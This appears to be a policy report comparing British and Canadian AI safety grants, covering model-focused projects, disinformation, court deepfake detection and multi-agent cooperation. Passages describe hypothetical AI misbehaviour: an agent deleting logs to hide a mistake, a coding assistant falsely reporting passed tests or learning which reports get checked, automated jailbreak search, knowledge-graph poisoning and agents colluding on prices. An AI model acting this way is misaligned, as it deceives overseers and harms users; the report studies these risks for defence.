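| June 2025 | 10 Catalyst Grants | C$100,000 for one year | 9 | 7 |
| November 2025 | 2 Solution Networks | C$700,000 over two years | 0 | 1 |
| February 2026 | 4 Alignment Project awards | C$165,000 for one year | 3 | 4 |
| March 2026 | 8 Catalyst Projects | Up to C$140,000 over two years | 0 | 2 |
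| All | 24 | | 12 | 14 |

A Chair reflects a researcher's standing in Canada's AI institutes more than their discipline. Régis, a law professor, holds one, as does Gillian Hadfield, whose Catalyst Grant draws on economics and political science. Hadfield's is the only one of the first ten grant descriptions that mentions a social science by name.

Even so, the October call funded people whom the first round had largely missed. Nine of the first ten grants went to people who already held one of CIFAR's own Chairs, but none of the last eight did. Two of the last eight teams include a Chair (Zhijing Jin and Kevin Leyton-Brown), but each is named second, behind a lead from outside the Chairs programme.

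### By subject or by lead

Britain seems to have divided the field by what a team studies, and Canada by who leads the study. Two British projects from the previous section show how this difference affects which projects fit. The Parity Model was a poor fit for AISI's rule because it would change how a program makes decisions. With the philosopher Ruth Chang as primary investigator, it would have suited CIFAR's October call very well if the team had worked in Canada. Brian Sheil's project on AI in the public sector fits AISI's idea of systemic safety, but CIFAR's rule would have barred someone whose expertise was in construction engineering from being its primary investigator.

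Two of the March awards would probably have failed AISI's test. Clemens Possnig's team wants to use economic theory to let communities steer a model's behaviour, and Matt Ratto's team is building modules that would help a model reason about social context. Both teams plan to change models, but they met CIFAR's condition because of who leads them.

But the contrast describes only one Canadian round. Hemmadi and Lowey's accounts of the first call mention topics and funding amounts but no rule about discipline. The Alignment Project selects by subject. In spring 2026 CIFAR returned to subject matter for a second call for Solution Networks. According to Memorial University's summary, *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026), CIFAR would reject any proposal that relied solely on technical solutions, such as better machine-learning algorithms, or that aimed mainly to produce new knowledge. A team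 working on synthetic content had to include an AI technical expert and someone from the social sciences, humanities or law. Applications closed on 21 April for up to three networks, and a search found no announcement of the winners.

This rule is better than AISI's because the word "solely" allowed a team to improve a model as long as the team also changed something outside the model. A team with both kinds of expertise would have had a reason to study the two faults in the Tesla crash Dobbe discusses together.

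The choice of project leads had a fairly strong effect on the subjects studied. Seven of the first ten projects were mainly about AI systems, compared with two of the last eight. The numbers are small, and one or two projects could be classified differently, but the social scientists mostly proposed to study people and institutions, even though CIFAR had also invited them to work on architectures and training.

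### Five projects on the models themselves

Five of the 24 projects focus so closely on models that they are hard to fit under any definition of safety at the scale of society. Two come from the first Catalyst Grants and three from the Alignment Project. The plans below are as CIFAR announced them.

Brooks wrote that **Yoshua Bengio** would train AI to explain what people say by looking for their hidden reasons, and would check how accurate the explanations are. Language models, in a sense, also often say things for reasons they do not state. Bengio's tool is a generative flow network, a neural network that learns to produce each possible answer with a probability proportional to that answer's score. Much other training pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answer.

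Suppose someone posts online that a medicine works, and only three kinds of people might do so. The score of each explanation is the share of people of that kind multiplied by the chance that one of them would write the post.

| Explanation | Share of people | Chance of posting | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine and recovered | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 50% |
| Sells the medicine | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 30% |
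| Is repeating a rumour | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 20% |

A model that always gave the best explanation would answer that the writer had recovered and never mention the seller. A flow network would give the explanation involving the seller in three answers out of ten. With only three explanations, the proportions can be worked out by hand, but ordinary language allows far too many explanations to list, so the network has to learn to draw from them in the right proportions without listing them.

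Bengio's eventual aim is a guardrail that monitors AI agents, where the less likely explanations matter most. If an agent asks to delete a log file, the most likely reason is routine tidying, but a monitor should still account for a 5 per cent chance that the agent is hiding a mistake. The explanations are hard to check because nobody has a reliable record of why a person wrote a sentence, let alone why a model did.

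Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is pursuing a similar idea, a "scientist AI" that would set guardrails for agents, according to BetaKit. In September 2026 the federal government said it would invest C$150 million in LawZero, and Germany promised a further €100 million (Yoon, 2026, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?*). Canada's investment is more than five times the value of CIFAR's agreement for AI safety research. Yoon did not mention the Catalyst Grant, so this report does not count the investment as a result of that grant.

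**Gauthier Gidel** plans to automate the search for inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards. Gidel intends to borrow from long-established methods for computing small changes to a picture that make an image-recognition program misidentify it. Text is harder because a word has to be replaced with another word, whereas a pixel can be made very slightly darker. Developers could run such a tool before releasing a model, then train the model on the failures they find.

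If the tool found nothing, that would show only that one search method had failed, and people with more time or other methods might still succeed. The tool could also help an attacker. Lowey reported that the Canadian programme's work would generally be open source, to invite outside scrutiny. That is a good default for a study of courtrooms but less suitable for an automatic attacker, and CIFAR's announcement does not cover how Gidel will release the tool.

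**Linglong Kong** proposes a statistical framework for fine-tuning a model while it is in use, using as few examples as possible. The aim is to correct faults such as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task.

Suppose a coding assistant sometimes reports that its program has passed a test when it has not. Its developer corrects 500 of these false reports, and after that the checks find no more. The assistant may have learned to report honestly, or it may have learned which reports people check, and the corrections are equally consistent with both. Kong's project could show that corrective training is trustworthy, or that developers need more fundamental safeguards. The second finding would be more valuable because developers rely so heavily on further training to fix the problems they find.

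**Yonatan Kahn**'s project at the University of Toronto is the least connected to settings such as hospitals and courts. Theories of how neural networks learn often assume very simple data, while real models learn from internet text, whose underlying structure nobody knows. Kahn proposes a middle course, using simulated data from high-energy physics. A physicist can set the mass of a particle in a simulation, generate the debris from thousands of collisions and train a network on the debris alone. Because the physicist knows the mass, they can check whether the network has learned it or only patterns that correlate with it.

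Kahn also hopes to use such data to study scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink predictably as its size and training data grow. The data provide the ground truth that Bengio's explanations lack. The project's weak point is that a theory may predict learning well on collision data but fail on language. CIFAR justifies the project as a way to understand how AI learns, and any gain in safety would come through other people's work.

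**Bei Jiang**, at the University of Alberta, studies failures so rare that ordinary testing will never show them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, and testers try it 10,000 times. The chance that they see no failure at all is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.99.

So the model almost certainly passes. If people then use it ten million times a day, it will give about ten dangerous answers every day. A second model that fails ten times as often would still pass the same test about nine times out of ten, so the test hardly distinguishes them.

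If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 tests, that limit is 3 in 10,000, or up to 3,000 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. This is one reason a report of no failures is of little use without the number of tests. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published advice in July 2026 on what evaluators should share about their results.

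Jiang wants to apply statistical tools that other fields already use for rare events. A common one is importance sampling, in which testers focus on cases where failures are likely and then correct for having oversampled them. If one conversation in 10,000 is a long one in which the user keeps pushing against a refusal, and the model fails in 1 per cent of those and nowhere else, 10,000 tests on such conversations would show about 100 failures. Multiplying the 1 per cent by the one in 10,000 gives an overall failure rate of one in a million, from the same number of tests that previously showed nothing. If the failures come from a kind of conversation that nobody thought to test, the estimate will be too low.

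*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses extrapolation. It starts from the probability that each test question will draw out a bad answer. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of questions grows. By following that trend, the paper's method forecast failures at up to a thousand times as many questions as the testers had tried, for example at ten million uses after 10,000 tests.

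### What "societal" adds

Jiang's arithmetic already has society in it, because a failure rate of one in a million only becomes a problem when a great many people use the model. The rest of the calculation is about what happens next. A rough formula is

harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches × damage from each.

Work on models mostly lowers the failure rate. AISI's systemic programme was mainly for work on the other three terms. Canada's single heading would be an advantage if the terms affect one another, which they probably do.

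Suppose the ten dangerous answers a day are wrong doses of medicine, and pharmacists catch nine of them, so one patient a day receives a wrong dose. The developer then halves the failure rate, and the system gives only five wrong doses a day. Because the pharmacists now rarely see an error, they check less carefully and catch only seven in ten. As a result, 1.5 patients a day receive a wrong dose, even though the model has improved. This sort of case illustrates Dobbe's point that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Neither a statistician studying the model nor a sociologist studying the pharmacy would find the problem alone.

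The word "societal" is justified when somebody studies the terms together, which sharing a budget does not ensure. CIFAR expects the winners of the October call to present their work at the programme's annual meeting, where a sociologist might meet a statistician such as Jiang, but each of the five model projects has a single named lead and a purely technical plan. Kahn's would have scored badly in the October call, which gives societal impact 35 per cent of the marks. It reached CIFAR through the Alignment Project, whose research agenda includes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) page *Probabilistic Methods*. That page covers both Jiang's problem, the estimation of rare failures, and Bengio's method, generative flow networks. AISI therefore places this work under alignment, separate from its systemic grants, while Canada counts the same kind of work and the study of Indigenous governance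 as one field.

In June, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) launched an AI strategy that promised to expand CAISI's ability to run transparent evaluations of AI models. Canada is thus building up its model testing after its grants, whereas Britain began with testing.

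## False content, persuasion and evidence in court

The British and Canadian programmes are most alike in their work on false content, and some researchers appear in both. Both programmes aim to protect information integrity, which means that people can find accurate information, see where it came from and have good reasons to rely on it. Demos, a British think tank, uses the similar term "epistemic security" for a society's ability to produce and handle trustworthy information.

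AI can damage information integrity in different ways. A false story can reach millions of people in an afternoon, and it is mostly up to platforms, publishers and whoever has the facts to respond. A chatbot can change one person's mind in a private conversation that no fact-checker sees, and everything it says may be true. Someone can also submit a fabricated recording as evidence in court, where it has to fool only a judge or jury.

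### False stories in a crisis

Sam Stockwell, Alexander Babuta and Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute won an AISI grant to study AI-enabled disinformation during security incidents. The institute published *Adding Fuel to the Fire* in February 2026. In *Meta Oversight Board*, written evidence to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, Stockwell (2025) had described the project as part of AISI's programme and promised its report for early 2026, so the publication counts as a result of the grant.

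Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and ran a simulated security incident. They identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI played some part in spreading false or inflammatory material.

One of the earliest cases followed the murder of three girls in Southport, north-west England, in July 2024. A website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. Rumours spread that the killer was a Muslim immigrant, extremist groups used them to organise protests, and days of riots followed. According to the Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*, the Turing team found that whoever set up the site had used a service that advertises AI-written content to people seeking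 passive income. The site's content seems to have had little human editing.

*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) examines AI's role in how content is made, spread and read. After the Southport attack, people used AI to make songs that called on listeners to "hunt down" groups they associated with the attacker. When a car hit crowds at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade in 2025, fake accounts produced 40 per cent of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker, apparently to earn money from the attention. After the Bondi Beach terrorist attack in Australia in late 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image had more than 10 million views.

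People also ask chatbots about breaking news. A chatbot has no training data on an event that happened an hour ago, so it has to search the web, where reliable pages may not exist yet. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called a genuine police video of a London protest fake, and that claim drew two million views. It also called a fake image of the Bondi attack authentic.

It is hard to tell how much difference AI made. A parliamentary inquiry into the Southport riots blamed the lack of official information about the suspect for allowing rumours to spread, and people can invent a false name without AI. Stockwell cited an analysis that found people were three times as likely to view xenophobic AI-made material with violent themes as non-synthetic content during the riots. But the violent themes, rather than the use of AI, may have drawn viewers. The list of 15 crises includes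 only cases that involved AI, so it can't show how much harm AI added without a comparison with crises that didn't.

Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* quoted Stockwell as saying he had no evidence that AI had directly influenced an election result. AI tools accounted for only about 4 to 5 per cent of the disinformation in the 2024 European elections.

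The Turing team wanted the government to write a crisis plan for AI-driven falsehoods, with indicators to monitor and thresholds for stepping in. They wanted chatbots to warn users during an incident that the chatbots' answers may be unreliable. They also asked Ofcom, the communications regulator, to look at the advertising money behind sites like Channel3Now. Their report cited a count of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages.

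The advertising proposal seems the strongest of these. Money was a motive at both Southport and Liverpool, and a regulator can act on advertising without help from AI developers. The proposal would do little about the Bondi image, since a pro-Kremlin network presumably doesn't depend on advertising. The chatbot warning needs developers to cooperate, and users may learn to click past it.

### Rating websites and checking claims

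Stockwell also suggested to Meta's Oversight Board that social media and messaging apps should have fact-checking built in. His example was LINE, a messaging app in Taiwan, where users can send links to a chatbot that compares them with claims people have already checked. Users made more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the Covid-19 pandemic. That shows people will use such a service, but not whether the answers changed what they believed.

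The AI Security Institute (AISI) funded a second project on misinformation, "Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity". Michael Bronstein and Shenyang Huang of Oxford lead it with Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill University and Mila. According to AISI, the project aims to develop tools that help users judge how reliable content is.

*CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a very large dataset for predicting which websites are credible. All three leads are among its 12 authors, so the paper is probably linked to the grant, though shared authors don't prove that AISI paid for the work.

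Most automatic fact-checking looks at one claim at a time. Kondrup and colleagues rate the source instead. They built a monthly map of the web in which each point is a website and each line is a link from one site to another. The map for October 2024 has 50.3 million sites and 1.1 billion links, along with 159 gigabytes of text from the sites' pages. Their models then learn from the following evidence:

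- **Text.** A language model turns the words on a site into a list of numbers that roughly captures their meaning.
- **Links.** A second model learns from a site's neighbours on the map, and did best when it looked three links away.
- **Time.** The system averages both over successive months.

The case for using links is that the owner of a fake news site can rewrite its pages in an hour but can't easily get reputable sites to link to it. The results support using links. In sorting sites into credible and not credible, the best text-only model was right 73 per cent of the time in December 2024 and the best links-only model 69 per cent. A model with both reached 84 per cent, and averaging over months raised that to 85 per cent. Always giving the same answer would have scored 53 per cent.

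In a second task, the models predicted the scores, from 0 to 1, that experts had given to 11,520 news sites. The best model was off by 0.107 on average. The paper compares this with an error of 0.162 from asking GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to rate each site by its address. That is a weak baseline, since giving every site the average score produces an error of 0.167. A fairer comparison is with the best of the older methods, which had an error of 0.145. The best model's error is about a quarter lower than that.

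The 85 per cent figure is weaker evidence about misinformation than it seems, because most of the 662,575 labelled sites that Kondrup and colleagues assembled come from lists for catching phishing, in which criminals imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Only 4,818 come from lists about misinformation. A model trained on those alone was right 47 per cent of the time across all the types of site, which is worse than tossing a coin. A phishing page is entirely fraudulent, whereas a misleading news site may publish many accurate stories, so there is no reason to expect the two to look alike. The experts' scores for news sites are the better test for misinformation.

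The method would also have worked poorly on the Southport rumour, which spread within days, because the maps are monthly and by default the system drops any site with fewer than three links. A site set up a week earlier to make money from a tragedy might not be on the map. The web also changes quickly. Only 49 per cent of the sites in the three maps around the 2024 US election appear in all three.

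Rabbany also worked on a free, open-source fact-checker for the public, described in *Veracity* (Curtis, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2025). Users type a claim into an interface that looks like a messaging app. A language model decides whether to search the web, reads any results, and gives the claim a reliability score from 0 to 100 per cent with an explanation. The tool shows users the sources and their credibility ratings, and recommends sharing only claims that score above 60 per cent.

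Curtis and colleagues credit a Mila grant, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs and a Canadian government programme on digital citizenship for supporting Veracity, which did not result from the British grant. Their paper demonstrates the tool but does not test its accuracy. In the first hours of a crisis, Veracity would face the same shortage of reliable pages as Grok, but because it shows its sources, users could at least see how limited they are.

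Jean-François Godbout, a political scientist at the Université de Montréal who worked on both CrediBench and Veracity, leads one of the projects that CIFAR chose in March 2026. Davidson described experiments with Canadians in English and French that will measure how well AI corrects factual misconceptions in each community. Testing both languages makes sense because a fact-checker that relies on web searches may find fewer good sources in French, and the two communities may believe different false things. The team will use what it learns in Veracity and in teaching materials on critical thinking.

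Godbout's team will also study the ethics of tailoring corrections to how a person thinks. Tailoring might make corrections work better, but the same tool could probably also persuade people to believe false claims.

CIPHER, led by Matt Taylor and Brian McQuinn, is one of two Canadian projects that deal with deliberate attacks. It looks for foreign influence campaigns. Amii, the Alberta AI institute where Taylor works, describes it as a "human-in-the-loop" platform, meaning that software processes the volume of material and people oversee its judgements. People are needed because a foreign agent and an angry Canadian can post the same sentence. In 2026 Amii reported that CIPHER had received early-stage investment and was changing from a research project into a product for Canadian institutions, but it did not name the investor, the sum or any current user. Amii credits CIFAR's safety programme,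 so the platform is a result of the Canadian funding.

The other project is on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as a medicine and the illnesses it treats. AI systems can look up facts in these graphs instead of relying on what they learned in training. If an attacker adds a false link, every system that reads the graph may repeat it. The Turing team found attackers already trying to corrupt the sources that AI models learn from. Ebrahim Bagheri, a University of Toronto researcher, plans to develop defences for knowledge graphs under a grant separate from the one for the courts.

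### Changing minds in conversation

Most of what researchers know about AI and persuasion comes from single conversations. The best-known result is an encouraging one from DebunkBot, a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories using evidence chosen for the theory a person believes in. Stockwell reports that it reduced confidence in those theories by 20 per cent among 2,000 believers, and some of the reductions lasted two months. On average, someone who was 80 per cent sure of a conspiracy would have ended up about 64 per cent sure.

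The 2,000 participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which many committed believers would refuse to do. Still, if a chatbot can weaken belief in a conspiracy theory in a few minutes, a different one might weaken a true belief or change someone's vote as quickly. The participants also did not talk to the same chatbot every day, as people now do.

Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto plan to study the effects of repeated conversations with a chatbot. According to Davidson, they will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with people who talk to it once. They want to separate two possible causes of any difference, since people may trust a chatbot more as it becomes familiar, or the chatbot may argue better because it remembers what they told it. One way to do this is to give some of the repeat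 users a chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations. Any difference between these users and the one-time users would come from repetition, and any further difference for users whose chatbot has memory would come from tailoring.

A little arithmetic shows why single conversations are a poor guide. Suppose each conversation moves a person's view by *s* points on a 100-point scale, and a fraction *r* of the total movement survives until the next one. After many conversations the movement approaches

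*s* / (1 − *r*).

If *s* is 4 and half the effect survives from one conversation to the next, the total never passes 8 points, which is modest. If nine-tenths survives, the total approaches 40 points, enough to turn a supporter of a policy into an opponent. The first conversation has the same effect in both cases. People could also grow tired of the chatbot or begin to resist it, which would shrink *s*. The project's title mentions resistance as well as reinforcement.

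People who find the chatbot annoying may drop out between rounds, a well-known weakness of surveys of this kind. Those who remain would then seem easier to persuade than voters in general. Sevi and Mekik will need to check whether the people who leave differ from those who stay.

Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson, both at the University of Waterloo, will test a safeguard for public consultations, in which a government asks citizens for their views before making a decision. If officials or citizens get their background information from an AI system, bias in that information could affect the outcome, and human reviewers may be too slow to catch it. Wynes and Johnson propose a "red-team" safeguard, named after the security practice of having people play the attacker to find weaknesses. An AI system would look for bias in the information and counter it while people are still using it.

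They plan large survey experiments and "mini-publics", small groups of citizens who hear evidence and discuss it before giving a view. The mini-publics matter because discussion might correct a slant without software, or spread it from one member to the rest.

A slant is much harder to catch than a falsehood. For example, a briefing on whether a city should charge drivers to enter the centre could give three accurate paragraphs on the cost to shopkeepers and one accurate sentence on cleaner air. A fact-checker would find no errors, but most readers would come away against the charge. To notice what is missing, a red-team system would need some idea of what a balanced briefing contains, and that idea could itself be biased.

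A good experiment would therefore include people who see a fair briefing with the safeguard switched on. If their views end up different from those of people who read the same briefing without it, the safeguard itself is influencing opinion. CIFAR's description doesn't give the comparison groups or sample size for this project or for Sevi and Mekik's.

### Two kinds of AI evidence

Courts cannot leave a disputed recording unresolved in the way that a newspaper or a fact-checker can. A judge has to let it in or keep it out, and then somebody has to decide how much it is worth. One of CIFAR's two Solution Networks is trying to help. Bagheri directs it with Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer science professor at Waterloo, and the other members include legal scholars and specialists in language technology. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* sets their goal as a verification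 tool that supports human judgement and does not replace it. (A British project on AI agents in judicial decision-making deals with a different matter, the judge's own use of AI.)

Grossman and Paul Grimm, a former US judge, divide AI evidence into "acknowledged" and "unacknowledged". Wilbur (2026) explains the difference in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. With acknowledged evidence, such as a facial-recognition match or an AI reconstruction of a crash, both sides agree that someone used an AI system but argue about whether it works. Courts already have rules for this because it resembles other scientific evidence. American judges follow the *Daubert* standard and consider factors such as whether anyone has tested a method and how often it is wrong. Canadian courts have their own equivalent.

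In disputes over unacknowledged AI evidence, one side insists that a recording is real and the other says the events in it never happened. Grossman has heard of custody disputes in which one parent produced a recording of the other screaming at the children. If the recording is fake, nobody will tell the court which program made it, so the court has no method to examine. The judge has to decide whether the recording is authentic.

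The same picture can be either acknowledged or unacknowledged AI evidence. In September 2025, after the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, people ran the FBI's blurry photographs of a suspect through AI sharpening tools, and some of the results changed the shape of the face and the shirt. If a lawyer told a court about the sharpening, the picture would be acknowledged AI evidence, and the other side could call someone to explain how such tools invent detail. A witness who handed over the sharper picture without mentioning the sharpening would be offering unacknowledged evidence, perhaps unknowingly.

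The network also covers documents, including court filings that people write with chatbots and that may contain invented material. Bagheri told Brooks that the change is in scale and convenience, because forging evidence used to take a lot of time and money.

Grossman thinks existing commercial detectors are not good enough for courts. CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025) reported her view that they are opaque and largely unreliable, often flag genuine material as fake, and are biased against people whose first language isn't English. CIFAR adds that general-purpose tools do not fit legal procedure. Human experts are the usual alternative, but they are too expensive and slow to use for every video in family court. People who represent themselves are the worst off because they may have no way to challenge a fake.

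Given these complaints, Grossman wants a better tool that is free and open source, so that both sides can use and examine it. It should report a confidence level, indicate when the result is inconclusive, and give its reasons, such as odd shadows, clothing textures that don't look right, or a time stamp that doesn't match the device. A judge can weigh those reasons against the other evidence, and the person accused of forgery can respond to them.

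To train the tool, the team is pairing genuine images and documents with closely matched fakes, and will add audio later. The matching is important because if the genuine pictures were mostly of streets and the fakes mostly of faces, the tool could score well by telling streets from faces. The team will then hold contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past the tool.

### What a flag is worth

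How much a judge should trust a detector depends on its error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of exhibits that are fake. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine exhibits, and a court system runs 1,000 exhibits through it, 20 of which are fake.

The detector flags 18 of the 20 fakes. It also flags 49 of the 980 genuine exhibits, or 5 per cent. Only 18 of the 67 flagged exhibits are fake, so a flag is right about 27 per cent of the time. That would not be enough even in a civil case, where a judge usually asks whether something is more likely than not.

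These error rates are made up. Nobody has a good figure for the share of exhibits that are fake, so the table shows how the same detector performs at other base rates.

| Fakes per 1,000 exhibits | Fakes flagged | Genuine exhibits flagged | Chance that a flagged exhibit is fake | Chance that an unflagged exhibit is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 2.6% |
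| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% | 9.5% |

Running every exhibit through a detector would be a mistake, at least with error rates like these. The results would be more reliable for exhibits that one side already disputes for a specific reason, because more of those are likely to be fake. But a dispute alone is weak evidence of fakery, since someone caught on a genuine recording now has an incentive to call it a deepfake.

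The bias that Grossman describes makes the detector's flags less reliable for some people. If the detector wrongly flags 15 per cent of genuine documents by people writing in their second language, and 20 in every 1,000 of their documents are fake, it would flag 147 genuine documents and 18 fakes. Only about one flag in nine would be correct.

If only 20 exhibits in 1,000 are fake, the detector could wrongly flag only about one of the 980 genuine exhibits, a rate of roughly one in a thousand, for its flags to be 95 per cent reliable. By the rule of three, the team would have to test about 3,000 genuine exhibits without a false flag to be confident of a rate that low. The test exhibits would also have to resemble what people bring to court, such as badly lit phone videos and photographs of receipts.

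A detection tool's confidence score also depends on how common fakes were in its training data. When that data pairs each genuine item with a fake, half the items are fake. A score of "95 per cent likely to be fake" is then correct if half of all exhibits are also fake. If only 2 per cent are, an exhibit with the same score is about 28 per cent likely to be fake.

The tool could fix this by instead reporting the strength of the evidence, for example that it flags fakes 18 times as often as genuine exhibits, and leaving the judge to combine that with everything else in the case. Forensic scientists often present DNA matches this way. Judges and people without lawyers may find this format harder to understand than a percentage, which is a drawback in a tool for family courts.

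### Better forgeries

The main objection to the project is that detectors become less reliable as generators improve. A detector learns the mistakes that current generators make, and newer generators make fewer of them. An open-source detector may even help forgers, who can test a fake on it and keep making changes until the fake passes.

The team does not really dispute this. Yuntian Deng, who works on the technical side, compared the work to hitting a moving target and said it would never be finished. Grossman responds by pointing to who makes the forgeries. A parent who fakes a recording for a custody hearing uses a phone and whatever free program comes up online, and a tool that caught such fakes would help with much of what courts see. The team told Brooks that a tool that got even 50, 60 or 70 per cent of the way to ruling out synthetic content would be a big advance. That seems right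 within limits, since lay people mostly can't tell real images from fake ones.

But in a year or two, free apps may be able to make forgeries that now require an expert, so Grossman's answer holds only if someone keeps updating the tool. The researchers expect to produce a "minimum viable product" within their two-year grant, and Grossman has already said the team will need other funding afterwards.

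An out-of-date detector could do more harm than having none. In the last row of the table, half of the disputed exhibits are fake. If better generators cut the detector's catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent, it would miss 200 of the 500 fakes and pass 475 genuine exhibits. About 30 per cent of the exhibits it passed would then be fake, up from under 10 per cent, and a judge who remembered the tool as reliable would have no way of noticing the change. Publishing the detector's current error rates and the date of its last test would help.

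Provenance records would avoid the race, because the check would no longer depend on how convincing a fake looks. Grossman is cautious about them too, because people can strip a watermark from a fake or add one to a genuine file, and a common standard will take years to reach every phone and camera. Until then, courts can still use older tests that remain useful even as generators improve, such as asking who made a recording, asking for the original phone, and finding out whether anyone else was in the room.

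## AI agents that act for people and deal with each other

An AI agent can do harm directly, without deceiving anyone, because it books, buys, sends and deletes things on its user's behalf. It will also sometimes deal with other people's agents. Four British grants and five Canadian awards concern these agents, or the rules and preferences that should guide AI systems.

Several of the teams worry that agents that behave acceptably alone will produce bad results together. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, summarises a Cooperative AI Foundation report on the failures that arise when agents interact, including collusion, conflict and destabilising dynamics.

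### How acceptable agents produce bad results

Suppose four people each have an agent that draws on a shared resource, such as a forest or an online service that slows down when it gets too many requests. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, use a simple model of this. (An LLM is a large language model.) With four agents, the stock starts at 16 units. In each round a restrained agent takes an eighth of the stock and a greedy one takes a quarter. If R units remain, they grow to

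R + 2R(1 − R/16),

up to a maximum of 16. Four restrained agents take 8 units and leave 8, which grow back to 16, so they can go on like this indefinitely. Four greedy agents take everything in the first round and nothing grows back.

The table applies these formulas to 20 rounds in which no agent changes its behaviour. The figures are rounded.

| Greedy agents | Each greedy agent earns | Each restrained agent earns | All four earn |
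|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 160 |
| 1 | 46 | 23 | 115 |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 37 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 16 |

A single greedy agent earns 46 instead of 40, but each of the others earns 17 less. If a second agent turns greedy, its earnings fall from 23 to 12. Its owner may not expect this, because in every row the greedy agents earn twice as much as the restrained ones. Someone who compares earnings with a neighbour will want to copy the greedy agent.

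Restraint among agents can also harm buyers. Suppose two sellers each have an agent that decides every day how much of the same product to sell, and the price is 12 minus the total they sell. If each agent chooses its best response to the other, both sell 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16 a day. If both sell only 3, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. An agent that then sells 4.5 earns 20.25 that day, a gain of 2.25. But if the other agent responds by selling 4 from then on, the first can earn at most 16 a day, 2 less than before, so after two such days it has lost more than it gained. The agents can therefore settle on the higher price without exchanging a message.

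Economists call this a Cournot game. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), language-model agents played one, along with a game about sharing a network, and tended to cooperate if given the opportunity. Such cooperation would help in the forest, but among sellers it harms buyers. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation as an open problem in policing agents.

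Cascades can happen whatever the agents' motives. For example, four mobile phone masts might each be carrying 80 calls, with a limit of 100. If the agent running one mast detects a fault and shuts it down, its 80 calls move to the other three masts. Those masts now have about 107 calls each, so their agents shut them down to prevent damage. The whole area loses its signal even though each agent followed a reasonable rule.

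Syed Zaidi, Zeinab Nizami and Maryam Hafeez of the University of Leeds won a British grant to study how AI agents make strategic decisions and cooperate in telecom networks, and what this means for safety and governance. A search of a large preprint server found no paper from the project.

### Measuring cooperation

Among the British grants, Yali Du's at King's College London comes closest to measuring the problem directly. The university's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition* (2025) describes a plan to evaluate how common generative AI models work together, and whether they behave cooperatively or exploitatively. Du gives the example of two driverless cars turning into the same road from opposite sides, which block traffic if both keep giving way and crash if neither does.

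Richard Willis, the project's postdoctoral researcher, gave a more everyday example in STAI CDT's *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role* (2025), an interview for a doctoral training centre in safe and trusted AI. An assistant asked to book a doctor's appointment could take the earliest slot or leave it for a patient who may need it more urgently. Willis worried that competition would push developers to build assistants that always take the slot, and promised a set of tests that developers could run on their own models.

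The 2026 paper by Willis, Du and two colleagues provides those tests as open-source software. It credits a numbered grant from EPSRC, which helped run AISI's competition, but does not name AISI. It is still reasonable to count the paper as a result of the AISI grant, because STAI CDT describes Willis's post as part of Du's AISI project and the software matches what Willis promised. The basic method appeared earlier, in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, which credits other funding and came out in January 2025, before Willis started the job.

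The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small, cheap models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked each model to write a strategy in plain English and then turn it into a program. Half the requests called for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The programs then played against each other. This was much cheaper than asking a model for every move, and it allowed groups of up to 256. A developer can also read a program and reject it before anyone uses it.

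There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds.

- **Public goods.** Each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among everyone.
- **Collective risk.** If at least half the players contribute, they avert a disaster and everyone gains two units. A player who does not contribute saves one unit.
- **Common pool.** This is the forest from the first table.

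The models wrote 9,216 strategies in all, and the user's wording strongly affected them. In the public goods game, Claude's collective strategies contributed 68 per cent of the time and its selfish ones 8 per cent, averaged over every sequence of moves that three opponents could make over seven rounds. GPT's figures were almost the same. Gemini's were 39 and 14 per cent, so it responded much less to the instruction.

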